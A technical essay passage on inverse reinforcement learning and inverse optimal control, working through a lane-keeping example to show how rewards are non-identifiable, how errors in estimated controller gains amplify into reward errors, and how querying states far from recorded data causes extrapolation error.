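These are five independent equations for five unknowns. Once the estimates of the controller and the dynamics have settled, the two equations from any query are weighted sums of the same five. The reward stack in the simulation held 50 queries, so 95 of its 100 equations were redundant. Adding queries or choosing different states does not change the solution, though the choice of states affects how fast the estimator converges.

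The dynamics enter the result too. If $\dot e_2 = \theta_1e_1 + \theta_2e_2 + \theta_3\mu$, the same steps give

$$q_1 = r\left(k_1^2 - \frac{2\theta_1k_1}{\theta_3}\right), \qquad q_2 = r\left(k_2^2 - \frac{2(k_1+\theta_2k_2)}{\theta_3}\right).$$

For this linear problem, an observer could compute the reward at any time by inserting its latest estimates of two gains and three constants into a formula, with no reward stack, purging or queries. Querying evaluates that formula indirectly here, but it is more useful in nonlinear problems where matching coefficients by hand is impractical, because the observer can impose the optimality equations at many chosen states and solve the resulting regression.

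### Whether raw data would have been enough

The best argument for fitting the controller first is that the recorded pairs stay usable when the model of the dynamics improves, while the reward equations do not. A controller can also have fewer unknowns than the reward problem. In Town and colleagues' example with three states and three controls, the controller has nine gains, while the reward problem has 14 unknown cost and value weights.

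But an observer could give the reward equations the same advantage by storing the raw measurements and recomputing the coefficients. Self and colleagues did not test this alternative. The calculation below uses their published equations but is not their result.

In the simulation, the observer measures the full state without noise, and each raw entry would hold the state, the reference and the total control. Once the estimated dynamics are correct, the recomputed equations match the true system's exactly, and any three entries with different ratios of $e_1$ to $e_2$ determine all five unknowns. The published gains imply that the deviation spirals towards zero with a cycle of about nine seconds, so the ratio takes every possible value in the first five seconds. Raw storage would therefore have recovered the same weights from the same trajectory, so the simulation provides no evidence that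 queries were needed.

A complication in the tracking problem also favours raw storage. To get $\mu$ from the total control, the observer has to subtract the steady control

$$u_d = \frac{-(2+\theta_1)\,x_{d1} - \theta_2\,x_{d2}}{\theta_3},$$

which depends on the unknown constants. With raw storage it can recompute $u_d$ along with everything else. A controller fit that uses $\mu$ directly is no longer independent of the model, contrary to the claim in the 2020 paper. That paper gives $u_d$ with its true coefficients and does not explain how the observer obtains them. Fitting the total control to the error and the reference together, as the group did in 2022, restores the independence, but there are then four gains to estimate instead of two.

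The run with queries could recover the reward only if the observer had also learned the dynamics from the early seconds, before the agent settled on its reference. Once the agent is on its reference, the total control is always $-1.5\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2$, so the observer cannot separate the effect of the control from the effect of the state. Data from this period cannot determine all three constants, however much of it there is.

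Fitting the controller first may still be worthwhile when measurements are noisy, because the states and actions decay much more slowly than the squares and products in the accounting identity. If the sensor error has a constant size, an observer can keep learning the gains from later data, where the squared terms are too small to distinguish from the noise. The group's simulations with queries had no noise, so they could not show this advantage.

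### What a perfect controller leaves open

Even if the observer knows the controller exactly at every state, the formulas above give a single answer only because the observer has assumed that the state cost contains only $e_1^2$ and $e_2^2$. The cost could also include a term $2c\,e_1e_2$. With positive $c$, the driver minds an offset more when the vehicle is drifting further out than when it is coming back.

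Because $\dot e_1 = e_2$, the new term is the time derivative of $c\,e_1^2$. For any steering that brings the vehicle back to the centre,

$$\int_0^\infty 2c\,e_1e_2\,dt = -c\,e_1(0)^2 .$$

The driver cannot control the initial offset, so the term changes the total cost of every such plan by the same amount and leaves the best plan unchanged. With $c = 0.5$ and a start one unit off centre, the lowest attainable cost falls from 1.82 to 1.32, while the gains stay at 0.092 and 0.230. The gains are the same for every $c$ between −1 and 1, the range in which the state cost is never negative.

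The formulas for $q_1$ and $q_2$ do not change, but the coefficient of $e_1e_2$ now determines only the sum $v_1 + c$. This is the same shortfall of one equation that the previous section found when it allowed a product term in the cost. An observer that reports $c = 0$ has taken this value from its own list of features. Queries cannot show whether the driver minds drifting outwards more than drifting inwards.

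Bellman and Kalaba (1963) studied this problem in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, starting from an optimal policy and looking for the criterion "function or functions" that lead to it. A year later, Kalman asked whether one can recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost by observing optimal policies, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. The title of his paper, *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, raises the further question of which controllers are optimal for at least one such cost. A driver with gains of 0.2 on offset and 0.1 on drift returns to the lane without trouble, but the formula gives $q_2 = -2.9$ whatever the value of $c$, so no quadratic cost with a non-negative state penalty explains this driver. The inversion can therefore rule out a class of costs, though it cannot always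 identify a single cost within a class.

In machine learning the same ambiguity is called *potential shaping*. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, consider an agent that moves in discrete steps and discounts rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step. They show that adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ leaves the optimal policy unchanged, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state, called a potential. They also show that, apart from rescaling by a positive number, no other transformation is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy without further assumptions about the environment. The term $2c\,e_1e_2$ is a continuous, undiscounted case of potential shaping, with $\Phi = -c\,e_1^2$.

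More rewards can explain the same behaviour when the environment is fixed. For example, the cost $(\mu + k_1e_1 + k_2e_2)^2$ penalises the driver only for departing from their own steering rule. The cost is zero when the driver follows the rule, so the rule is optimal, and a cost of this form can "explain" any behaviour. The 2020 method excludes such costs by assuming that the cost contains no products of state and action. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result and characterises the full set of transformations that preserve optimal policies.

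Cao and colleagues count the remaining freedom for agents with finitely many states and actions. Their agent also values randomness, to a degree $\lambda$, so it takes every action with some probability and better actions more often. This should help an observer, because the probabilities show how much better one action is than another. But for every function $v$ of the state, exactly one reward makes the observed policy $\pi$ optimal with $v$ as its value function:

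$$f(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a|s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,v(s') + v(s),$$

where $T(s'|s,a)$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ after action $a$. The policy places no restriction on $v$. Setting $v = 0$ leaves $\lambda\log\pi$, which rewards the agent for doing what it already does, much like the driver who is penalised only for breaking their own rule.

They tested this with ten states and five actions, which makes 50 unknown rewards. The policy provides 40 independent numbers, which leaves ten degrees of freedom in the rewards. Their algorithm received the exact policy and the exact transition probabilities, as if it could query a perfect controller and a perfect model without limit. The rewards it learned from six random starting points reproduced the policy with errors of about $10^{-4}$ in the action probabilities, but they did not match the true reward.

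Researchers can still estimate an equivalent cost, one that produces the same controller, as Town and colleagues do. In their simulation, they added a known signal of 20 sine waves to the demonstrator's control to make the data rich. The estimated gains approached the true ones, but the estimated state and action cost matrices converged to different values from the demonstrator's. The solution depended on the estimator's initial guess, as in the group's earlier trials.

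The ambiguity in Town and colleagues' example has a different source from the vehicle's. After a change of coordinates, their system splits into parts that do not affect each other, like the linearised longitudinal and lateral motions of an aircraft. Multiplying the whole cost of one part by three leaves both controllers unchanged, so the observer cannot learn how the demonstrator weighs one part against the other. When they changed a single entry of the dynamics matrix from −0.2 to 1, the system no longer split, and the same estimator recovered the true cost.

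### What a second environment or discount rate adds

An observer needs stronger assumptions or a new kind of observation to narrow the set of possible rewards further. Cao and colleagues prove that observing two agents with the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities can determine the reward up to an added constant. The two problems must differ enough that no non-constant change to both agents' value functions produces the same change in the reward. In their ten-state experiment, the algorithm consistently recovered the reward up to a constant when given two policies, one optimal for a discount factor of 0.95 and the other for 0.25. They also show that two discount rates are enough in a one-dimensional linear-quadratic problem with noise.

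The lane example shows why discounting helps. If the driver discounts future costs at a rate $\rho$, integration by parts gives

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\,2c\,e_1e_2\,dt = -c\,e_1(0)^2 + \rho c\int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}e_1^2\,dt .$$

The last term is an extra penalty on the offset. With $c = 0.5$ and a discount rate of 10 per cent per second, the driver steers as if the weight on offset were 1.05 and there were no product term. A driver with the same cost and no discounting steers as if the weight were 1. An observer who knows both discount rates can compute $c$ from the difference. This estimate is sensitive to error because the observer has to divide by $\rho$, which turns an error of 0.01 in the apparent weight into an error of 0.1 in $c$. Cao and colleagues note that, in general, the stability of such a reconstruction depends on how well conditioned the combined equations are.

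A finite horizon can also help determine $c$. If the cost stops accumulating at time $T$, the product term adds $c\,e_1(T)^2$, which the driver can influence, so the steering shortly before $T$ depends on $c$. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which a finite horizon determines a reward that does not vary over time. The observer must know the terminal reward and needs many demonstrations to learn a policy that changes with the time remaining.

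Watching the driver in a second vehicle may add no information about the reward. A heavier vehicle, or one with more damping, changes the equation for $\dot e_2$, but the offset still changes at the rate $e_2$, so the product term is still a time derivative and has no effect on the steering. To add information, the second vehicle would need a different relation between offset and sideways speed, for example through a steering system that moves it sideways directly.

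Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a test for whether two environments differ enough to identify the reward. They build a matrix from the transition probabilities and discount factors of both agents. With $|S|$ states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank $2|S|-1$. They warn against applying the test directly to estimated transition probabilities, because small errors can change the rank. An observer could then mistake estimation error for a sufficient difference between the environments.

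Some rewards cannot be recovered however many agents the observer watches. Rolland and colleagues prove this for problems with an exogenous variable, one that depends only on its own past, such as wind. A driver may dislike windy days, but nothing they do changes the wind, so that dislike alone does not affect how they steer. Restricting the reward to a few known features can remove such ambiguities, as leaving out $e_1e_2$ does for the vehicle, but the recovered reward then depends on the restriction being right.

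The observer does not always need to resolve the ambiguity. Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which a reward that fits two agents produces an optimal policy in a third environment, even if it is not the true reward. An engineer who wants to reproduce the driver's priorities in a heavier vehicle can use any $c$ between −1 and 1, if the discount rate is unchanged. In a vehicle whose steering moves it sideways directly, however, the wrong $c$ would generally give the wrong steering.

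## How an error in the controller becomes an error in the reward

In practice, the observer never estimates the controller exactly. A small error in the gains can become a much larger relative error in the inferred reward. This is called *error amplification*. Self and colleagues do not report how sensitive their recovered weights are to the gains, but the formulas in the previous section make this sensitivity easy to compute for the lane example.

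### Changing the gains by a few per cent

With the action weight fixed at 10, the gains $k_1$ on offset and $k_2$ on sideways speed determine the two state weights:

$$q_1 = 10k_1 + 10k_1^2, \qquad q_2 = 10k_2 + 10k_2^2 - 20k_1 .$$

The table shows the weights an observer would infer if its model of the dynamics were perfect but its gains differed slightly from the exact values, 0.0916 and 0.2302.

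| Error in $k_1$ | Error in $k_2$ | Inferred $q_1$ | Inferred $q_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| none | +10% | 1.00 | 1.34 |
| +10% | none | 1.11 | 0.82 |
| +10% | +10% | 1.11 | 1.16 |
| +10% | −10% | 1.11 | 0.49 |
| +20% | −20% | 1.22 | −0.02 |

The weight on offset always has about the same percentage error as its gain. The weight on sideways speed, $q_2$, is much more sensitive because it is the difference between two larger numbers. The terms in $k_2$ add up to 2.83, and the term in $k_1$ subtracts 1.83. Raising $k_2$ by 10 per cent adds 0.34 to the first number, which is 12 per cent of that number but 34 per cent of the difference. If $k_1$ is too high and $k_2$ too low, their effects on $q_2$ add up. When both are off by 20 per cent in those directions, $q_2$ is slightly negative, and no cost of the assumed form with a non-negative state penalty fits the estimated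 controller.

For small errors, the relative error in $q_2$ is about 3.4 times the relative error in $k_2$ minus 1.8 times the relative error in $k_1$. If the two gains have independent standard errors of 5 per cent, the standard error of $q_2$ is therefore about 19 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for $q_1$.

The amplification is worse when the true weight is small. If a driver minds drifting only a tenth as much, then $q_2 = 0.1$ and $k_2 = 0.166$. The same subtraction now leaves 0.1 instead of 1, and a 1 per cent error in $k_2$ changes $q_2$ by about 22 per cent. Underestimating $k_2$ by 5 per cent makes the inferred weight negative. An observer would find it hard to tell this driver from one who does not mind drifting at all. In the 2022 simulation, where the true $q_2$ is 3 and the action weight is 50, a 1 per cent error in $k_2$ changes $q_2$ by only about 1.9 per cent.

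A controller can fit the observed steering closely and still give a large error in $q_2$. Suppose the observer has mostly seen the vehicle just after a gust, drifting outwards at 0.4 times its offset per second. In these states, the gains affect the steering only through $k_1 + 0.4\,k_2$. The gains in the last two rows of the table leave this sum almost unchanged, so they reproduce the steering to within 0.1 per cent, yet one pair halves $q_2$ and the other makes it negative. If the record instead shows the vehicle returning at half its offset per second, it determines $k_1 - 0.5\,k_2$. Overestimating $k_1$ by 10 per cent then means overestimating $k_2$ by 8 per cent, and $q_2$ rises by only 9 per cent.

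Errors in the model have a similar effect. If the observer has the exact gains but overestimates the vehicle's own damping by 10 per cent, it infers a $q_2$ of 1.23.

### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Self and colleagues proved in 2020 that the errors in both the controller weights and the reward weights are *uniformly ultimately bounded*. That is, each error eventually enters a ball around zero and stays there, and the time it takes to do so does not depend on when the estimator starts. The ball need not be small, so the factors that determine its radius matter.

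Their first theorem concerns the controller. With its constants collected, the bound is

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\,\bigl\|W_u-\hat W_u(t)\bigr\| \;\le\; 2\sqrt{\frac{\overline\Gamma_u}{\underline\Gamma_u}}\;\frac{\alpha_u\,\overline\Phi\,\overline\varepsilon}{\alpha_u\,\underline k+\beta_u/\overline\Gamma_u}.$$

The left side is the size of the error in the controller weights after a long time. On the right, $\overline\varepsilon$ bounds the part of the demonstrator's actions that the chosen features cannot reproduce, and $\overline\Phi$ bounds the size of the stored feature matrix. The number $\underline k$ is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of $\Phi^T\Phi$, and $\underline\Gamma_u$ and $\overline\Gamma_u$ are lower and upper bounds on the matrix $\Gamma_u$. The gain $\alpha_u$ and the forgetting factor $\beta_u$ come from the controller's update law. If the features are exact, as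 they are for the vehicle, $\overline\varepsilon$ is zero and the error goes to zero. The theorem assumes that the observer measures states and actions without noise.

The second theorem concerns the reward and value weights $W$ at the purge times $T_s$, when the algorithm replaces its stored equations:

$$\limsup_{s\to\infty}\,\bigl\|W-\hat W(T_s)\bigr\| \;\le\; 4\sqrt{\frac{\overline\Gamma}{\underline\Gamma}}\;\frac{\alpha\sqrt{2a^2+b^2}}{\alpha\,\underline\sigma+\beta/\overline\Gamma}, \qquad b = E\,(c_1+c_2E).$$

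Here $\underline\sigma$ is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of $\hat\Sigma^T\hat\Sigma$, the excitation of the reward stack. The symbols $\alpha$, $\beta$ and the bounds on $\Gamma$ have the same roles as before. The term $a$ is proportional to the approximation error that remains when the observer writes the reward, the value function and the dynamics as combinations of its chosen features. The term $E$ is the final bound on the controller error from the first theorem plus the final bound on the model error. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the true weights, the dynamics and the region from which the observer draws its queries. The paper prints $\overline\Gamma$ in one constant where the derivation needs $\underline\Gamma$, and the formula above corrects this.

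Queries can raise $\underline\sigma$. They also replace old equations, so $E$ reflects the latest controller and model instead of the first ones. But they cannot reduce the final error of the controller or the model, make an inadequate set of features adequate, or raise $\underline k$.

Once the stack is well conditioned, extra queries stop helping even with $\underline\sigma$. With the paper's constants, doubling the number of stored queries quadruples the numerator of the bound but at most doubles the excitation in the denominator. The bound therefore gets worse, although this results from crude estimates in the proof. For the vehicle, an observer with the gains in the fifth row of the table will converge to $q_2 = 0.49$ whether it uses ten queries or ten thousand.

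Self and colleagues proved a simpler version in 2022 that also covers the case in which the observer has to estimate the state. The bound is proportional to the sum of the approximation error, the final controller error and the final model error, again divided by a measure of excitation. If the features are exact and the observer's estimates of the state and the dynamics have no remaining error, the error in the reward weights goes to zero. They add that one could estimate the convergence time, though only conservatively.

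This special case requires a persistently informative signal, which a demonstrator that settles permanently does not provide. The controller stack then stops changing, so the controller error is guaranteed to vanish only if the state estimates became exact while the vehicle was still off its reference. The controller error did go to zero in the 2022 simulation, but the theorem does not explain why this should happen with a demonstrator that has settled.

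Neither paper evaluates its bound for the simulated problem. The theorems show that the estimator is stable and which errors affect the result, but the perturbation table is more useful for judging the size of an actual error.

### How far the set of compatible rewards moves

Without an assumed form of cost, many rewards are compatible with a single policy. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* (2025) notes that this remains true whether the demonstrator is modeled as optimal, nearly optimal or partly random. It is then more natural to ask how far a small error in the policy moves the whole set of compatible rewards.

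Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, studied this question for problems with finitely many states and actions. The *feasible reward set* consists of all rewards under which the demonstrator's policy $\pi$ is optimal. They show that a reward belongs to it exactly when one can write it as

$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,V(s') \;-\; \zeta(s,a)\,\mathbf 1\{\pi(a|s)=0\},$$

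where $p(s'|s,a)$ is the probability of moving from state $s$ to $s'$ after action $a$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $V$ is any function of the state, and $\zeta$ is any non-negative function. The indicator $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The terms in $V$ are potential shaping. The last term is a penalty on actions the demonstrator never takes. Its size is free because the behaviour shows that those actions are no better than the chosen one, but not how much worse they are.

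This form separates the two sources of error. The estimated transition probabilities affect only the terms in $V$, and the estimated policy affects only the penalty. For every reward in the true set, there is one in the estimated set that differs from it at each state and action by at most

$$\zeta(s,a)\,\mathbf 1\{\pi(a|s)=0,\ \hat\pi(a|s)>0\} \;+\; \gamma\,\Bigl|\sum_{s'}\bigl(p(s'|s,a)-\hat p(s'|s,a)\bigr)V(s')\Bigr| ,$$

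where $\hat\pi$ and $\hat p$ are the estimates. The policy contributes an error only where the estimate includes an action that the demonstrator never takes. To remove that contribution, the observer needs to identify just one of the demonstrator's actions in each state. The converse guarantee, that every reward in the estimated set is close to one in the true set, requires the observer to identify all of them. The two requirements coincide if the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state.

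Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined both directions into a single bound. Their problems last for $H$ steps, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. Let $\mathcal R$ be the true feasible set and $\hat{\mathcal R}$ the set computed from the estimates. The distance $D(\mathcal R,\hat{\mathcal R})$ is the smallest number such that every reward in either set has a counterpart in the other that differs from it by no more than that number at any state, action and step. Then

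$$D(\mathcal R,\hat{\mathcal R}) \;\le\; \frac{2\rho}{1+\rho},$$

$$\rho = \max_{s,a,h}\,(H-h+1)\Bigl(\bigl|\mathbf 1\{\pi_h(a|s)=0\}-\mathbf 1\{\hat\pi_h(a|s)=0\}\bigr| + \sum_{s'}\bigl|p_h(s'|s,a)-\hat p_h(s'|s,a)\bigr|\Bigr).$$

The subscript $h$ marks the step, from 1 to $H$, and the factor $H-h+1$ is the number of steps left, including the current one. Suppose there are ten steps, the observer has identified the demonstrator's actions correctly, and the errors in the transition probabilities add up to at most 0.01 for each state and action. Then $\rho$ is at most 0.1, and the sets are no more than 0.18 apart. If the estimate instead contains a single wrong action at the first step, $\rho$ is at least 10 and the bound is at least 1.82. A bound that large guarantees almost nothing, because two rewards between −1 and 1 can differ by at most 2.

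The bound is therefore of little use for an estimated steering controller. If the controller's gains are off by 1 per cent, its action differs slightly from the true one at nearly every state, and an analysis based only on whether the actions are identical counts each small difference as a complete mistake. The lane formulas are more useful because they account for how close the estimated action is to the true one.

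The result also assumes that the observer restricts only the range of the reward. Metelli and colleagues show that it can fail under several common restrictions. In one example, the reward depends only on the state, and the expert picks the action that is slightly more likely to lead to the better of two states. An arbitrarily small error in the transition probabilities can make that action appear less likely to lead there. The observer then concludes that the expert does not prefer the better state, and the two sets of rewards are at least 1 apart. In another example, the observer assumes that every action the expert avoids is worse by at least a fixed margin, and a small error leaves no compatible reward. The lane observer also restricts the reward by requiring non-negative state weights and a known form of cost, and errors of 20 per cent likewise leave it with no admissible solution.

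Even an observer who knows the expert's policy exactly needs many samples of the dynamics to estimate the feasible set. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, an error of at most $\epsilon$ and a failure probability of at most $\delta$, Metelli and colleagues prove that some problems require a number of samples of order

$$\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}\left(\log\frac1\delta+S\right).$$

Sampling every state, action and step equally often achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors, and halving the error takes about four times as many samples. The 2021 and 2023 analyses both let the learner ask the real expert for an action in any state. The estimated controller was introduced to replace that access. *Offline Inverse RL* deals with fixed data sets that may cover only some of the states. It points out that an earlier method for such data works only if the policy that collected the data is close enough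 to the expert's.

The finite results do not extend easily to large problems. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) shows that, without further assumptions, no method can learn the feasible set efficiently when the state space is large or continuous, even if the rewards and transition probabilities are linear combinations of known features. The paper proposes measuring how compatible a given reward is with the demonstrations, which does not require reconstructing the whole set.

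### Whether a wrong reward still produces good behaviour

One could reply that errors in the weights matter little if the inferred reward still leads to good behaviour. For continuous states and actions, Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces*, give a guarantee of this kind. They define a cost as approximately feasible if it violates the optimality conditions for the expert's policy by at most $\varepsilon$. A policy that is optimal for such a cost is then nearly as good as the expert's under at least one exactly feasible cost, and the loss is at most

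$$\frac{2-\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon .$$

With a discount factor of 0.95, this is $21\varepsilon$. However, the exactly feasible cost in the guarantee need not be the one the expert is minimising, and the dynamics have to stay the same.

In the lane example, one can test the reply against the true cost. The observer that overestimates $k_1$ by 10 per cent and underestimates $k_2$ by 10 per cent infers weights of 1.11 and 0.49. Solving the control problem for these weights with the original dynamics returns the observer's estimated gains. If a vehicle with those gains starts one unit off centre, its true cost is only 0.3 per cent above the minimum. The loss is small because the true gains minimise the cost, and near a minimum the cost rises with the square of the error.

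In a vehicle with different dynamics, the result depends on how strongly the optimal gains respond to $q_2$. If sideways speed changes at the rate $\theta_1e_1+\theta_2e_2+\theta_3\mu$, the optimal gain on it is

$$k_2 = \frac{\theta_2}{\theta_3} + \sqrt{\left(\frac{\theta_2}{\theta_3}\right)^2 + \frac{q_2}{r} + \frac{2k_1}{\theta_3}} .$$

When steering has a weak effect on the vehicle, $\theta_3$ is small and the term in $k_1$ dominates, so an error in $q_2$ hardly matters. The term in $q_2$ dominates when the effect is strong. The table compares three vehicles, all with the driver's true priorities and the same start. Its last column shows the loss from copying the driver's exact gains into the new vehicle without inferring a reward.

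| Vehicle | Gains from the true cost | Gains from the inferred cost | Loss with the inferred cost | Loss from copying the exact gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.092 and 0.230 | 0.101 and 0.207 | 0.3% | none |
| Twice as heavy | 0.092 and 0.346 | 0.101 and 0.338 | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| Steering ten times as strong | 0.270 and 0.346 | 0.287 and 0.279 | 2.8% | 16% |

The reply is right for the heavier vehicle, where the error in $k_2$ shrinks from 10 to 3 per cent. With stronger steering, the error grows to 19 per cent, and the loss is almost ten times what it was in the original vehicle. Even then, the inaccurate reward does much better than the correct controller for the original vehicle, because the new vehicle needs different gains and only a reward allows the observer to compute them.

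This advantage disappears if the errors in the gains are larger. An observer with errors of 20 per cent in each gain infers a slightly negative $q_2$ and might set it to zero to get an admissible cost. The resulting controller loses only 1.2 per cent in the original vehicle, but it loses 16 per cent with stronger steering, about as much as copying the driver's exact gains. Good performance in the original vehicle therefore does not show that the reward is accurate enough to transfer.

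In their 2021 analysis of transfer, Metelli and colleagues assumed that every reward compatible with the expert's behaviour in the first environment is also compatible with how the expert would behave in the second. Under that assumption, an error in the reward matters most at the states and actions that the optimal policies for the true and estimated rewards visit often. Their 2023 paper shows that, for a given accuracy in the reward, the guaranteed limit on the loss in the original environment grows in proportion to the number of steps. These are worst-case limits, and the lane vehicle's loss stays far below them when its dynamics don't change. In the original vehicle, optimising for a weight of 0.49 instead of 1 barely changes the outcome, but an observer who wants to know how much the driver minds drifting needs the weight itself.

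## Querying states far from the observed data

The perturbation table in the previous section assumed a linear controller, so the observer could misestimate only two gains. Noise in the recorded actions causes such errors, and more data reduce them. If the controller has a different shape from the one the observer assumes, the fit can be good at every recorded state but poor elsewhere (*extrapolation error*), however much data the observer collects from the same region.

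### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose the state is a single number $x$, the action sets its rate of change directly, and the demonstrator minimises the total of a state cost $q(x)$ and the squared action:

$$\dot x = u, \qquad \int_0^\infty \left(q(x)+u^2\right)dt .$$

The equation for the optimal control is $-2u = V'(x)$. Inserting it into the accounting identity $V'(x)\,u + q(x) + u^2 = 0$ gives

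$$q(x) = u^*(x)^2 .$$

Let the true controller be $u^* = -\tanh x$, which is close to $-x$ near zero and levels off at $-1$ for large $x$. The observer has seen the demonstrator only at states between −0.3 and 0.3, where the linear estimate $u=-x$ overstates the size of the action by at most 3 per cent. At $x=2$ the estimate gives an action of −2 and an inferred cost of 4, while the true action is −0.964 and the true cost is 0.93. The inferred cost also grows too quickly, rising from 4 to 9 between $x=2$ and $x=3$ while the true cost rises only from 0.93 to 0.99.

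Here the inferred cost is 6 per cent too high at $x=0.3$ and more than four times too high at $x=2$. If the true controller were a line and noise had made the estimated slope 3 per cent too steep, the inferred cost would be 6 per cent too high at every state.

A closer fit does not solve the problem. The cubic $u=-x+x^3/3$ matches the true controller to within about 0.1 per cent over the recorded range, nearly thirty times better than the line. But at $x=2$ it returns +0.67, which pushes the state away from zero, and the inferred cost is 0.44.

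Querying the line again at $x=2$ returns −2 every time, so repeating the query cannot reveal the error. Repeated queries can make the result worse if the observer also keeps recorded pairs in the regression. If the observer assumes $q = w\,x^2$ and fits $w$ by least squares to the squared actions, each pair's influence on $w$ is proportional to $x^4$, so one query at $x=2$ counts as much as nearly 2,000 recorded pairs at $x=0.3$.

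### Choosing the query states

Distant queries help the regression for the same reason. Suppose the assumed cost is $w_1x^2+w_2x^4$. Between 0 and 0.3, the second feature is tiny and rises almost in step with the first, so the regression can hardly separate them. Spreading the same number of queries evenly between 0 and 2 raises the smallest eigenvalue by a factor of about 400,000, but it also raises the largest error in the line's actions from 3 per cent to over 100 per cent. A rule that picks queries by their effect on the smallest eigenvalue, as history-stack selection does for recorded data, would therefore favour states where the observer has never tested the controller.

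In the 2020 simulation, Self and colleagues drew the queries from a fixed square without checking how far they were from the recorded states. The constants in their bound on the reward error are maxima over the region containing the queries, so a larger region can increase them but not reduce them, although it may also increase the excitation in the bound's denominator.

Their proof also has a gap, because it uses the final bound on the controller's weights as if it were a bound on the controller's actions. The error in an action also includes the error from what the features cannot reproduce at the queried state, and the theorem about the controller bounds this second error only at recorded states. For the line $u=-x$, this second error is less than 0.01 over the recorded range and about 1 at $x=2$.

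Extrapolation is valid when the features are exactly right. With linear dynamics, a quadratic cost over an infinite horizon and no limits on the control, as in the 2020 simulation, the optimal controller is linear everywhere. But a good fit over a narrow range cannot confirm that the controller is linear beyond it, so the observer needs information about the demonstrator that the recorded pairs do not contain. For example, a real steering wheel has a stop, so a driver who steers in proportion to small offsets cannot do so for large ones.

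The usual cost features may be wrong even when the controller is linear. *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty* (2026) shows that the standard quadratic cost is generally too restrictive for linear systems with uncertain dynamics, and adds a cross term between state and input to the cost.

### Computing nearby actions from a solved problem

Engineers also need actions at many states when they train a neural network to imitate *model predictive control* (MPC). An MPC controller plans over a finite horizon by solving an optimisation problem, applies the first action and solves again at the next step. The network can run faster, but training it may take thousands of solved examples. Krishnamoorthy (2020), in *A Sensitivity-based Data Augmentation Framework for Model Predictive Control Policy Approximation*, solves the optimisation problem at a few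 states and calculates how the solution changes nearby.

Let $p$ be the starting state and let $s$ contain the planned states and actions, together with the multipliers on the constraints. The conditions for an optimum have the form $\varphi(s,p)=0$. Differentiating them gives

$$\frac{ds}{dp} = -\left(\frac{\partial\varphi}{\partial s}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial\varphi}{\partial p} .$$

Following the slope of the solution at the solved state gives approximate actions for any number of neighbouring states with little computation. The error is at most a constant times the square of the distance from the solved state. It is zero for a linear model with a quadratic cost, as long as the same constraints stay active. Where the active constraints change, the solution has a corner that the slope cannot capture, so Krishnamoorthy discards those points.

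A small example in the paper shows why inexact pairs can still help. A seventh-order polynomial fitted to four exact points passed through all of them but missed the true policy between them. With four more points, taken along the tangents at the original four, it followed the policy closely.

In a simulated chemical reactor with two state variables, Krishnamoorthy solved the MPC problem at 64 states and added 23,516 pairs in 176 seconds. Solving the problem exactly over the same grid took about three and a half hours. A neural network trained on only the 64 solutions did not reproduce the controller, but one trained on the enlarged set performed almost as well as one trained on exact solutions across the grid. The method also worked for a building heating controller with eight inputs, using 330 exact solutions and 6,600 added pairs.

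The added pairs are less accurate when the solved states are further apart. *An Improved Data Augmentation Scheme for Model Predictive Control Policy Approximation* (Krishnamoorthy, 2023) therefore corrects each approximate solution with further Newton steps until it satisfies the optimality conditions to within a chosen tolerance. The table gives the results for an inverted pendulum, with roughly 10,000 pairs in each case.

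| Exact solutions | Largest error, slope only | Largest error, corrected | Time, slope only | Time, corrected | Time to solve every pair exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.34 | 0.0074 | 4.9 s | 12.0 s | 466 s |
| 9 | 12.51 | 0.028 | 0.45 s | 8.7 s | 456 s |
| 1 | 79.88 | 0.018 | 0.15 s | 13.0 s | 543 s |

With correction, a single exact solution was enough to cover the whole range of states. For a quadcopter with 12 state variables, computing 20 exact solutions and 10,000 corrected pairs took 100 seconds, while solving every pair exactly took 850 seconds.

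An IRL observer cannot use this method on a controller whose cost is unknown, because the optimality conditions contain that cost. In the scalar example, the tangent at $x=0.3$ predicts an action of −1.85 at $x=2$, and only someone who knows the cost could correct this to −0.964. Krishnamoorthy does suggest using the method in inverse optimal control. It suits an engineer who knows the cost of a complicated MPC controller and wants a simpler cost that reproduces its behaviour.

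### Limiting the damage when the cost is unknown

An observer who doesn't know the cost function can still limit how far it queries if it has a bound on the controller's second derivative. For $\tanh x$, the second derivative never exceeds 0.77 in size, so a tangent is wrong by at most $0.385\,d^2$ at a distance $d$. The observer can therefore query up to 0.16 beyond the recorded range and keep the error in the action below 0.01, provided it has estimated the tangent accurately. At $x=2$ the bound allows an error of 1.1, which is larger than the true action.

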